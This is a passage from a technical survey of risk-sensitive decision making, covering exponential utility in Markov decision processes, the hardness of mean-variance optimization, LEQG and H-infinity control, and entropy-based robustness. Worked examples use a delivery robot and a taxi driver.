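Exponential utility also makes the certainty equivalent of several independent gambles equal to the sum of their separate certainty equivalents. At $\theta = 0.001$, the company whose robots make 100,000 trips would therefore value the fast trips at about 337,000 points and choose the slow route's 400,000, although the fast trips are almost certain to earn more. A company of that size can absorb larger losses and should use a much smaller $\theta$, but the formula does not make this adjustment. Howard and Matheson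 concede that few decision makers would accept the delta property in all circumstances, but recommend it as a useful approximation.

### Howard and Matheson's recursion

Howard and his colleague James Matheson accepted the approximation because it is useful for sequences of decisions. They published *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* in 1972, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit the paper with founding and naming the field.

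Let $p_{ij}^a$ be the probability that action $a$ takes the process from state $i$ to state $j$, and $r_{ij}^a$ the reward for that move. Let $D_i(n)$ be the smallest achievable expected value of $e^{-\theta X}$, where $X$ is the total reward over the $n$ steps that remain. A small $D$ is good, since the certainty equivalent is $-(1/\theta)\ln D$. With no steps left, $D_i(0) = 1$. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the reward from the next step comes out as a factor:

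$$D_i(n+1) = \min_a \sum_j p_{ij}^a\, e^{-\theta r_{ij}^a}\, D_j(n).$$

This is the Bellman equation with multiplication in place of addition. Rewards already earned multiply the value of every option by the same factor, so they cannot change which action is best. The robot that needed 14 points over two days had to keep track of its total, but a decision maker with exponential utility needs to know only the current state and the number of steps left. Vivek Borkar turned the same recursion into a learning algorithm three decades later.

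Howard and Matheson test the method on a taxi driver who works in three towns. In each town the driver can cruise for passengers or go to a taxi stand, and in two of the towns he can also wait for a radio call. If he cruises in town 3, his next trip takes him to town 1 with probability 1/4 for a fare of 10, to town 2 with probability 1/4 for a fare of 2, or stays within town 3 with probability 1/2 for a fare of 8. If he goes to the stand, the probabilities for the same three destinations are 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, and the fares are 6, 4 and 2.

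At $\theta = 1$, which is very cautious for fares of this size, a driver in town 3 with one trip left should go to the stand. The average fare there is 4, against 7 for cruising, but a fare of 2 is half as likely, so the certainty equivalent is higher, at 3.47 against 3.38. With two or more trips left, the driver should cruise, because a fare of 2 from cruising leads to town 2, where cruising brings 14 or 18 on the next trip, while a fare of 2 from the stand leaves the driver in town 3. This policy is computed by recursion, working backward from the last trip.

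### Long horizons and the largest eigenvalue

For a process that runs indefinitely, the total reward grows without limit, so Howard and Matheson look at how fast its certainty equivalent grows. Fix a policy and arrange the numbers

$$q_{ij} = p_{ij}\, e^{-\theta r_{ij}}$$

in a matrix $Q$. Each additional step multiplies the list of $D$ values by $Q$. After many steps, every entry changes by the same factor at each step, and this factor is the largest eigenvalue of $Q$, written $\lambda$. One more step then adds

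$$g = -\frac{1}{\theta} \ln \lambda$$

to the certainty equivalent, whatever the starting state. Howard and Matheson call $g$ the certain equivalent gain. It is the most a decision maker would pay for one more step when many already remain. For the robot that starts from the depot every morning, the matrix has a single entry, and $g$ is just the certainty equivalent of one trip.

Howard and Matheson find the policy with the highest $g$ using a form of policy iteration, which alternates two steps. The first evaluates the current policy by solving $\lambda u_i = \sum_j q_{ij} u_j$ for the largest eigenvalue and the corresponding positive numbers $u_i$. The second picks, in each state, the action that makes $\sum_j q_{ij}^a u_j$ smallest. They prove that every change of policy raises $g$. Since there are finitely many policies, the procedure must stop, and it can only stop at a best one. In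 the taxi driver example, which has 18 policies, it never needed more than three rounds.

A risk-neutral driver should always go to the stand, which earns 13.3 per trip on average. This policy remains best until $\theta$ reaches about 0.1. Above that, the driver should cruise in town 1, from about 0.17 also in town 3, and from about 0.25 in every town. Cruising everywhere earns only 9.2 per trip on average, but at $\theta = 1$ its certain equivalent gain is 8.48, compared with 4.07 for always going to the stand.

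Nearly all of that 4.07 comes from the case where a driver at the stand in town 3 gets the worst fare there on every trip, forever. That fare pays 2, ends in the same town, and has a 1/8 chance of occurring on each trip. If $Q$ contained only this move, its eigenvalue would be $\tfrac{1}{8}e^{-2}$, which gives a gain of 4.08. The chance of ten such trips in a row is about one in a billion. The corresponding bad run under cruising pays 8 per trip, which is why cruising scores so much higher. Over a long horizon, a large $\theta$ can bring the exponential criterion close to worst-case planning, so a designer should check which events determine most of the result.

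According to Biswas and Borkar (2023), in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, Howard and Matheson's method also assumes that under every fixed policy, each state can eventually be reached from every other and the process does not move in a fixed cycle. *Multiplicative Markov Decision Chains* (1984) finds the same restriction in earlier work on such products by Richard Bellman and Petr Mandl, and aims to remove it.

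*Growth Rates and Average Optimality in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Chains* (Sladký, 2008) gives an example of what can go wrong without the assumption. Its decision maker is risk-seeking, but the example also works for a risk-averse one if rewards become costs. A machine starts with a fault that has a 50% chance of lasting through each day. Each day it lasts costs 1, and once it clears it never returns. The expected total cost is 1, so the long-run average cost per day is zero. For $\theta$ below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the long-run gain is also zero. Above that value, the exponential of the cost grows faster than the probability of a lasting fault shrinks. At $\theta = 1$, a decision maker who starts with the fault values the machine as if it lost 0.31 every day forever, while one who starts without the fault still puts the gain at zero. The long-run value now depends on the starting state,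 so a single number $g$ can no longer describe a policy.

### What discounting changes

The recursion so far gives later rewards the same weight as earlier ones. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the quantity inside the exponential is

$$\theta r_0 + \theta\gamma\, r_1 + \theta\gamma^2 r_2 + \dots,$$

so the decision maker treats the reward at step $t$ with risk aversion $\theta\gamma^t$. Discounting shrinks later stakes, and someone with exponential utility is nearly risk-neutral about small stakes. The best action in a given state can therefore change over time even though nothing about the environment does.

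For the delivery robot, let $\theta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and assume again that a robot that collides is back in service the next day. On the first morning, the robot should take the slow route, since 0.001 is above the break-even value of 0.00063. Its effective risk aversion then falls by 10% a day, to 0.00066 on the fifth morning, which is still above break-even, and 0.00059 on the sixth, which is below it. The best plan is therefore to take the slow route for five mornings and the fast route after that. This plan has a certainty equivalent of 42.8, compared with 41.3 for always going fast and 40 for always going slow.

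An operator who cares about collisions is unlikely to want this plan. The sixth morning is as dangerous as the first, and a robot that planned afresh that day would choose the slow route. The plan makes sense only if the operator cares less about a collision because it happens next week. In many applications, designers choose $\gamma$ for mathematical convenience, but with exponential utility that choice also determines how quickly the robot becomes less risk-averse.

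Stratton Jaquette first noticed this effect in the 1970s, according to Zhang, Sinha and colleagues in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. In 1987, Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel showed how to handle it. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026), they proved that the best rule needs only the state and the time, not past rewards. The decision maker has to solve a separate problem for each level of risk aversion $\theta, \theta\gamma, \theta\gamma^2, \dots$, and each solution depends on the next.

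That list never ends, but its members approach zero, so one can cut it off. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* describes methods from 2023 that use the ordinary risk-neutral policy after a chosen number of steps and work backward from that point. For the robot, five steps are enough for the exact answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy that changes only during the first $N$ periods can come arbitrarily close to the optimum, and that $N$ grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Without discounting, the difficulty can disappear. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) states that when all rewards are non-negative, some fixed rule with one action per state is always optimal for exponential utility.

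### Why so few criteria fit the Bellman equation

Howard and Matheson chose the exponential because it was convenient, and for decades nobody knew whether some other measure of risk might work as well. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, settled the question for problems with a finite horizon and no discounting. Apart from the mean, exponential utilities are the only continuous criteria that a Bellman-style recursion can always optimize exactly. (Any criterion that ranks all distributions in the same order counts as the same one.)

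Their proof uses the two older ideas. The recursion chooses an action in one state regardless of what might have happened in other states. This works only if a preference for one distribution over another survives mixing both with the same third distribution. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a continuous criterion with this property must be an expected utility. The recursion also doesn't use rewards already received, so a preference must survive adding the same sure amount to both options. This requirement is nearly the delta property, which only linear and exponential utilities have. Quantiles and averages of the worst outcomes fail the first requirement. Tracking the whole distribution of the return doesn't help, because the recursion still has to choose an action in each state without information about what came earlier.

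The theorem applies to recursions that use the original states. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* shows that an ordinary Markov decision process can handle other utilities if its state also includes information such as the reward so far. Marthe and colleagues accept this but note that the resulting algorithms require much more computation.

### Variance as the rival criterion

Many analysts would still rather state their attitude to risk as a limit on variance, which is easier to explain than an exponential. For a fixed policy, variance causes no trouble. Sobel worked out formulas for the variance of a discounted return in 1982. If $V(s)$ is the policy's expected return from state $s$, its variance from that state satisfies

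$$\sigma^2(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big] + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, \sigma^2(s').$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome of the next step, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after it. For a robot that always takes the fast route, the equation becomes $\sigma^2 = 2{,}575 + 0.81\,\sigma^2$, which gives a standard deviation of about 116 around the mean of 49.

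Finding the best policy is much harder. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* notes that Sobel gave no algorithm for it. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) explain in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that the formulas do not lead to a convex problem, the kind for which standard methods reliably find the best solution.

Variance violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the later part of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from the point where it begins. In a two-step example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the decision maker then chooses between a sure 1 and a sure 0. Considered alone, the second step favors the 1, because both choices have zero variance. But if the total must have zero variance, the decision maker has to take the 1 after a first payment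 of 0 and refuse it after a first payment of 1, so that the total is always 1.

Penalizing variance can also lead to bad choices in a single step. If the robot's slow route came with a free lottery ticket that had a 1% chance of winning 1,000, the mean would rise from 4 to 14 and no outcome would get worse. But the variance would rise from 0 to 9,900, so at $\theta = 0.01$ the mean minus $\theta/2$ times the variance would fall from 4 to −35.5. The exponential certainty equivalent would correctly rise from 4 to 5.

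The best policy under a limit on variance may have to choose actions at random, as with the limit on collisions. In another of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, one action has a reward with mean 0 and variance 0, the other has a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance must not exceed 1/2. Always choosing the second action breaks the limit, but choosing it with probability 1/4 keeps the variance below 1/2 and earns 1/4 on average. A decision maker who cannot randomize can instead base the choice on an irrelevant past event, such as which of two equivalent states the process passed through.

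Their main result is that finding a policy under a limit on variance is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with the length of the input would prove that P equals NP. An ordinary Markov decision process of the same size can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty appears in a process built from a list of whole numbers. With probability 1/2, the process stops at once with a total of 0. Otherwise it visits one state for each number, and in each state the decision maker either gains or loses that number of points. The total has zero variance only if it is 0 in both cases, so the gains and losses must cancel. This is possible with 3, 5 and 8, since $3 + 5 - 8 = 0$, but not with 3, 5 and 9. Finding a zero-variance policy therefore requires splitting the list into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is a known NP-hard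 problem.

The hardness proof relies on rewards that can be very large and precise. If all rewards are whole numbers of modest size, the decision maker can add the running total to the state. The mean of the total and the mean of its square then depend linearly on how often the decision maker takes each action in each state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this to get as close as desired to the best trade-off between mean and variance by solving a series of linear programs, a standard type of optimization problem. The running time grows with the size of the rewards instead of with their number of digits. This method does not work for policies that may depend only on the time and the original state, and for them the problem stays NP-hard even when the numbers are small.

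An earlier response, by Jerzy Filar, Lodewijk Kallenberg and Huey-Miin Lee in 1989, was to penalize the variability of individual rewards instead of the variance of their total. This penalty depends only on how often each action occurs in each state, so they could write the problem as a nonlinear program over those frequencies. But the frequencies contain no information about order. If one machine earns 10 and 0 on alternate days, its yearly total is almost certain. If a coin toss on the first day decides whether a second machine earns 10 every day or 0 every day, its yearly total is either 3,650 or nothing. Both machines earn 10 half the time on average, so both have a per-day variance of 25. The penalty therefore suits an operator who wants smooth output, such as a steady supply of electricity, but not one who fears a ruinous year.

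The original problem was still open in 2025, when *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* reported that no approach could efficiently optimize the mean and variance of the total reward over a finite horizon, although portfolio selection and inventory management both need one.

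## Control theory: exponential cost, games and robustness, 1966 to 1995

Finding the best policy under a limit on variance is NP-hard in a general Markov decision process. Control engineers mostly worked on a narrower class of problems, such as holding an aircraft at a set altitude, where both variance and exponential utility lead to simple formulas. From those formulas, they also learned that a risk-averse controller is less vulnerable to errors in its model, a property operations researchers had not been looking for.

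In this section, the controller minimizes the certainty equivalent of an uncertain cost $C$, which is $\frac{1}{\theta} \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]$. A positive $\theta$ still means risk aversion, although Whittle's papers and some others use a negative $\theta$ for it.

### Control that ignores the noise

Suppose an object is a distance $x$ from where it should be. An action $u$ moves it to $x-u$, and a random disturbance $w$ then pushes it to $x-u+w$. The disturbance is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\Sigma$, and the cost is

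$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R u^2 + S(x-u+w)^2\big],$$

where $R$ is the price of effort and $S$ the price of ending up in the wrong place. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* take this example from the mathematician Peter Whittle.

The mean cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}[R u^2 + S(x-u)^2 + S\Sigma]$. The noise adds $S\Sigma/2$ whatever the controller does, so the best action is $u = Sx/(S+R)$ for every noise level. If $R$, $S$ and $x$ are all 1, the controller should move the object halfway, whether $\Sigma$ is 0 or 100.

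Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence, which is different from the certainty equivalent of a gamble. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, trace it to work by Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957. The decision maker first solves the problem as though the future were known, then replaces the unknown values with forecasts.

The property holds for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the cost is quadratic. The lowest expected cost from state $x$ has the form $x^\top P x + p$. The matrix $P$, which determines the best action, comes from the Riccati equation, which does not contain the noise variance, so the noise affects only the constant $p$. If the measurements are noisy too, a Kalman filter estimates the state by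 correcting the model's prediction with each new measurement, and the controller uses this estimate as if it were the true state. Engineers can therefore design the filter and the controller separately.

Certainty equivalence requires that the noise be added to the motion. If the noise scaled with the action, so that the object moved to $x-(1+w)u$, larger actions would bring more noise, and the best action with all the constants equal to 1 would therefore drop from 1/2 to 1/3.

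### Minimal-variance control

In 1966, Michael Sain proposed controlling the variance of the cost as well as its mean. In the example, the variance is

$$S^2\big[\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma^2 + \Sigma (x-u)^2\big],$$

because a disturbance has a larger effect on a squared distance when the object is already far from its target. Adding $\theta/2$ times the variance to the mean has the same effect as raising the price $S$ of a displacement to $S(1+\theta S\Sigma)$. The best action now depends on the noise. With all the constants equal to 1 and $\theta = 0.5$, it rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

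In linear systems, the variance of the cost is manageable because, like the mean, it is a quadratic function of the state plus a constant. Mou, Liberty and colleagues write in *Linear Cumulant Control and Its Relationship to Risk-Sensitive Control* that Stanley Liberty noticed in 1971 that every cumulant of the cost has this form. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution, starting with its mean and variance, followed by measures of skewness and tail weight. Mou and colleagues consider only controllers whose action is a linear function of the present state. A controller that also tracked the cost so far might do better.

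### Jacobson's exponential cost

A year after Howard and Matheson's paper, Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, solved the linear problem with an exponential cost. Engineers call it the linear-exponential-quadratic-Gaussian (LEQG) problem. For the single object, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big] = \frac{e^{\theta R u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi\Sigma}} \int \exp\!\Big(\frac{\theta S}{2}(x-u+w)^2 - \frac{w^2}{2\Sigma}\Big)\, dw.$$

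The exponential of the cost grows with $w^2$, while the Gaussian density shrinks with it. If $\theta S \Sigma < 1$, the density shrinks faster and the integral is finite. Completing the square in $w$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\theta S\Sigma}}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\theta}{2}\Big[R u^2 + \frac{S}{1-\theta S \Sigma}(x-u)^2\Big]\Big).$$

The factor in front does not depend on $u$. What remains is the ordinary problem with $S$ replaced by $S/(1-\theta S\Sigma)$, so the best action is

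$$u = \frac{Sx}{S + R(1-\theta S\Sigma)}.$$

The table gives the results when $R$, $S$, $\Sigma$ and $x$ are all 1.

| $\theta$ | Best action, exponential cost | Its mean cost | Standard deviation of its cost | Best action, mean plus $\theta/2$ times variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the standard deviation by about 10% and raises the mean by less than 4%. Raising it further to 0.9 increases the mean much more for a similar cut in the standard deviation, since the disturbance alone keeps the standard deviation above 0.70.

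The two criteria give different actions because the factor $1/(1-\theta S\Sigma)$ equals $1 + \theta S\Sigma + (\theta S\Sigma)^2 + \dots$, and the mean-variance criterion uses only the first two terms. Each later term comes from one more cumulant. Mou and colleagues prove more generally that minimizing an exponential cost is the same as minimizing a weighted sum of all the cumulants, with weights $1, \theta/2, \theta^2/6$ and so on.

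A risk-averse controller here acts more forcefully. *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents* (Vitale, 2013) finds the same in a model of a central bank, where risk aversion leads to stronger interest-rate responses and less volatile inflation. The noise in these models does not grow with the action, so acting more forcefully adds no risk.

### When the criterion breaks down

As $\theta S\Sigma$ approaches 1, the best action approaches $x$, however large the penalty on effort. Once $\theta S\Sigma$ reaches 1, the expected exponential cost is infinite for every action, so the criterion can no longer rank them. Whittle called this extreme of pessimism "neurotic breakdown".

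*Risk Sensitive Utility* puts the breakdown at a higher value, $\theta = \frac{1}{\Sigma}\big(\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{R}\big)$, which is 2 when the constants are 1. The formula for $u$ divides by zero there, but the expected exponential cost is already infinite from $\theta = 1$ onward. The higher value would be right for a controller that could see the disturbance before acting. Vitale, who builds on Whittle's theory, describes the same failure at the lower value, saying that the problem has no solution once the worst possible disturbance is unbounded.

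Longer tasks break down sooner. Suppose the controller moves the object repeatedly and pays $\tfrac{1}{2}(Ru^2 + S x'^2)$ at each step, where $x'$ is the next position. With $n$ steps left, the certainty equivalent of the remaining cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}P_n x^2$ plus a constant. It starts from $P_0 = 0$, and

$$\frac{1}{P_{n+1}} = \frac{1}{S+P_n} + \frac{1}{R} - \theta\Sigma.$$

Without the last term, this is the Riccati equation of LQG control. Duncan and Pasik-Duncan point out in *Some Results on Optimal Control for a Partially Observed Linear Stochastic System* that Jacobson's general equation also differs from the standard one by a single term. The controller's action with $n+1$ steps left is $u = P_{n+1}x/R$.

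The recursion works only while $\theta\Sigma(S+P_n)$ is below 1. If all the constants equal 1, $\theta = 0.9$ works for one step but not two, since $P_1 = 0.91$ and $0.9 \times 1.91$ is about 1.7. Only values of $\theta$ up to 0.5 work for every finite number of steps. A designer who tunes $\theta$ on short runs may therefore find no solution for long ones.

### A game against the disturbance

When Jacobson completed the square, he had in effect replaced an average over disturbances with the single disturbance that makes the exponent largest. The same action therefore solves a problem with no randomness:

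$$\min_u \max_w\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[R u^2 + S(x-u+w)^2 - \frac{w^2}{\theta\Sigma}\Big].$$

An imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance $w$ to maximize the total minus a penalty that grows with the size of $w$. Whittle called this opponent the "phantom other". The opponent's best choice is $w = \theta\Sigma R u$, which pushes the object back the way it came. With the constants set to 1, this undoes half of the controller's move at $\theta = 0.5$ and 90% of it at $\theta = 0.9$. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the penalty becomes too large for any disturbance to be worthwhile, and the controller is risk-neutral again.

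Jacobson showed that this equivalence holds for linear systems in general. He also solved the risk-seeking case, which corresponds to a cooperative game where the imaginary player helps the controller.

Unlike in the worst-case approach, the opponent may choose a disturbance of any size, so the designer doesn't need to know the largest possible one. But the designer has to choose the penalty on disturbances, and if it is too low, the opponent can cause unlimited harm. The penalty becomes too low at the same point as Whittle's breakdown.

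Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, showed that a modified form of certainty equivalence still holds. The controller can use the ordinary risk-neutral rule if it replaces the average disturbance with the opponent's choice. At $\theta = 0.5$, that choice is 1/3, so the controller treats the object as if it were at 4/3 and moves it by half of that, about 0.67.

### Noisy measurements

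Jacobson assumed that the controller could measure the state exactly, in which case it can ignore the cost so far, as in Howard and Matheson's recursion. But an aircraft's sensors are noisy, which makes the past cost uncertain. Under an exponential cost, unlike in LQG control, the controller then has to take the past cost into account, because it is related to the aircraft's current state.

Suppose an object stood still for one step at an unknown position $x$, and that step cost $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$. The Kalman filter estimates $x$ as 1, with variance 1. With $\theta = 0.5$, weighting each possible position by the exponential of $\theta$ times its past cost multiplies the Gaussian density by $e^{x^2/4}$, which gives another Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2. The risk-averse controller therefore acts as if the object were twice as far from zero as the filter estimates, and as if its position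 were less certain.

Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson (1974), in *Optimization of stochastic linear systems with additive measurement and process noise*, found a solution that uses ordinary estimates, but it needs estimates of every state from the start of the run to the present, so the data keeps growing. The solution is simpler in two special cases. If only the final state has a cost, the present estimate is enough. This case suits a homing missile, where the final miss distance matters most, and Speyer applied an exponential cost to missile guidance in 1976. If no noise disturbs the system after the start, the controller needs the present estimate and one more vector that summarizes the path.

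Whittle's 1981 paper gave a compact solution for discrete-time systems. *Optimal control of partially observable stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index* (Bensoussan and van Schuppen, 1983; journal version 1985) did the same for continuous time. Many had thought the general problem had no solution with a fixed amount of memory. The paper's filter has the same structure as a Kalman filter, but it includes the cost of the state and reduces to the standard filter if that cost is zero.

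These papers give different but compatible answers about whether estimation and control can still be designed separately. Speyer and colleagues state that this separation holds, and Bensoussan and van Schuppen state that in general it does not. Both can hold because a controller can keep either standard estimates of the whole past or a single estimate of the present that depends on the cost function. In the second case, an engineer who changes the penalty on displacement must also redesign the filter. Whittle returned to the question of what separation means in this setting in *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986).

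### LQG control has no guaranteed safety margin

In 1978, John Doyle showed that standard LQG control has no guaranteed safety margin. When the controller has the exact state, the system is guaranteed to remain stable even if its actuators respond only half as strongly as the model assumes, or many times more strongly. This guarantee disappears when the controller relies on a Kalman filter's estimate of the state.

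Doyle's counterexample has two states, one control input and one noisy measurement. The designer chooses a weight $q$ on the state's cost and a noise intensity $\sigma$. Suppose the actuator's true strength is $m$ times what the filter assumes. The system can be stable only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{\big(2+\sqrt{4+q}\,\big)\big(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\,\big)}.$$

If $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, an actuator that responds about 6% too strongly makes the system unstable. The error needed to do this falls to 0.7% when both are 100, and to 0.01% when both are 10,000. Engineers had often raised $q$ and $\sigma$ because they believed this would make a design less sensitive.

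The controller in the counterexample is optimal for its model. Averaging over random disturbances did not protect it from an actuator error because, unlike random noise, the error persists and its effect depends on the controller's actions.

### The link to H-infinity control

H-infinity control, which George Zames proposed in 1981, limits the damage from any disturbance, random or not. The designer looks for a controller that keeps the energy of the errors (the sum of their squares) to at most a chosen multiple of the disturbance's energy. Early methods required solving a series of ever larger equations and produced complicated controllers.

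In 1988, Keith Glover and Doyle published much simpler formulas in *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound*. The formulas describe every linear controller that meets a given bound, using two Riccati equations, each the size of the original system. In *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers* (1988), Glover and Doyle also connected the field to Jacobson's work. They state that among all the controllers that meet the bound, the one that maximizes a certain entropy integral is the risk-sensitive controller for an indefinitely long run.

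A formula for the long-run certainty equivalent shows why. Let $g(\omega)$ be the factor by which the controlled system amplifies the energy of a disturbance that oscillates at frequency $\omega$. For one disturbance with variance $\Sigma$, the certainty equivalent of the cost per step is

$$-\frac{1}{4\pi\theta}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \ln\big(1 - \theta\Sigma\, g(\omega)\big)\, d\omega.$$

The integral of the logarithm is the entropy that Glover and Doyle maximize. The certainty equivalent is infinite if the amplification exceeds $1/(\theta\Sigma)$ over any range of frequencies, so any controller with a finite certainty equivalent meets an H-infinity bound, which tightens as $\theta$ grows. When $\theta$ is small, the formula reduces to the ordinary mean cost, half of $\Sigma$ times the average amplification.

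For the object that the controller moves repeatedly, with the constants at 1, the long-run results are:

| $\theta$ | Action | Mean cost per step | Guaranteed limit on energy amplification | Actual worst amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LQG) | $0.62x$ | 0.81 | none | 3.62 |
| 0.25 | $0.76x$ | 0.84 | 4 | 2.74 |
| 0.5 (limiting case) | $x$ | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |

No controller can get the worst amplification below 2. At $\theta = 0.25$, the controller achieves more than half of the possible improvement while its mean cost rises by only about 3%. Any fixed multiple of $x$ between about 0.58 and 1.21 meets the bound of 4. The risk-averse criterion selects $0.76x$ from this range because it also accounts for typical disturbances.

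Limiting the amplification protects against model errors, because such an error acts like a disturbance that depends on the state and the action. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the gain of the error times the gain of the controlled system is below 1. Gain here is a ratio of amplitudes, so it is the square root of the energy amplification. The LQG controller in the table is therefore guaranteed to tolerate errors with a gain of up to 0.53, and the limiting controller up to 0.71.

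The guarantee covers only the errors that the designer includes in the problem. To protect against Doyle's faulty actuator, the designer has to include a disturbance that acts through the actuator. When measurements are noisy, a bound may be impossible to meet even if the state could be controlled and estimated well enough separately. *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* (1989) gives conditions for meeting a bound, including one that links the solutions of the two Riccati equations.

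### Why aversion to risk protects against a wrong model

The connection does not depend on linear systems or Gaussian noise. Let $P$ be the designer's model, which gives a probability to every possible course of events, and let $Q$ be any other model. The relative entropy $D(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln (Q/P)]$ measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$. It is zero if the two agree, and it grows as data from $Q$ become easier to tell apart from data from $P$. For any cost $C$ whose expected exponential is finite,

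$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\theta C}\big] = \max_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[C] - \frac{1}{\theta} D(Q\,\|\,P) \Big\}.$$

The left-hand side is the certainty equivalent under the designer's model. On the right-hand side, an opponent chooses a model to maximize the mean cost minus a penalty for departing from $P$. Biswas and Borkar list this formula among the main tools for long-run problems because it turns risk-sensitive control into a zero-sum game.

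To prove it, define a tilted model $Q^*$ by multiplying the probability of each outcome under $P$ by $e^{\theta C}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1. Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C] - \frac{1}{\theta} D(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\theta C}\big] - \frac{1}{\theta} D(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

Relative entropy is never negative, so the left-hand side is largest when $Q = Q^*$. A risk-averse decision maker therefore evaluates each option as if high-cost outcomes were more likely than they are under the model $P$. Rearranging the formula also shows that if the true model is $Q$, the mean cost is at most the certainty equivalent plus $D(Q\,\|\,P)/\theta$.

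The delivery robot's fast route has a 1% chance of collision under the model. Under the tilted model with $\theta = 0.001$, the chance is 1.65%, above the 1.18% at which the slow route becomes better on average. The fast route's certainty equivalent is 3.4. If the true collision rate is 2%, the relative entropy is 0.0039, so the mean reward is guaranteed to be at least $3.4 - 3.9 = -0.5$. The true mean, −0.2, is above this bound.

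The guarantee weakens quickly as the model gets worse. At a true collision rate of 5%, it ensures only that the mean reward is above −38, while the true mean is −15.5. It also bounds only the mean under the true model, so it does not directly limit how bad the worst trips are.

A more serious limit is that tilting cannot account for events the model treats as impossible. It multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The robot's model assigns zero probability to collisions on the slow route, so no value of $\theta$ makes that route look worse. If collisions happen there, the relative entropy is infinite and the guarantee provides no protection. Gaussian noise gives some probability to disturbances of every size, which is one reason the protection works well in linear systems.

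The relative entropy penalty also does not reflect what engineers know about which errors are plausible. Raising the collision rate from 1% to 2% carries the same penalty whether the cause is a worn brake, which is likely, or a sudden change in the laws of friction. The designer can only set the overall size of the penalty, through $\theta$.

### Nonlinear systems

Most real systems are nonlinear, and for them the exponential problem no longer has exactly the same solution as a game without randomness. James, Baras and Elliott (1994), in *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, showed that the link still holds in a limit. They let the noise variance shrink toward zero while risk aversion grows, keeping their product fixed. Large disturbances become very rare, but the exponential gives them correspondingly more weight. In the limit,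 the problem becomes a game against an opponent who is penalized for each disturbance. If risk aversion shrinks instead, the result is ordinary risk-neutral control. In the linear example, the best action depends on $\theta$ and $\Sigma$ only through their product, so it does not change as the limit is taken.

The controller in this theory receives only noisy measurements. It maintains an "information state", a function that weights each possible present state according to the measurements and the cost that would have accumulated on the way there. A mean and a variance describe this function in a linear system, but in a nonlinear one it can have any shape, and the controller has to plan over all the shapes it might take. The theory is exact but rarely practical to compute. James and colleagues identify a condition under which it is optimal to use a simpler rule, proposed by Whittle and others,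 that plans over states instead of whole functions.

In 1995, Wendell Fleming and William McEneaney proved that, for systems that run indefinitely in continuous time, the long-run growth rate of the exponential cost is the value of a game with random noise. They also proved that this game becomes deterministic in the small-noise limit.

Baras and James (1997), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, extended the idea to systems with finitely many states and actions, the setting closest to a Markov decision process. The designer must assign a size to each way the system might depart from its expected next state. The aim is to keep the total cost below a chosen multiple of the total size of the departures, plus an allowance for not knowing the starting state. This is an H-infinity bound that does not require linear equations.

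### From engineering to economics

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought these ideas into economics in the 1990s. Their decision makers have a model of the economy but suspect that it is slightly wrong. Hansen and Sargent show that with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, a risk-averse decision maker who trusts the model makes the same decisions as a risk-neutral one who plays a game against an opponent that chooses the model's errors.

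One way to allow for discounting is to apply the exponential certainty equivalent at each step to the value of everything that follows. This keeps risk aversion constant over time, whereas applying the exponential only once, to the whole discounted total, makes it fade.

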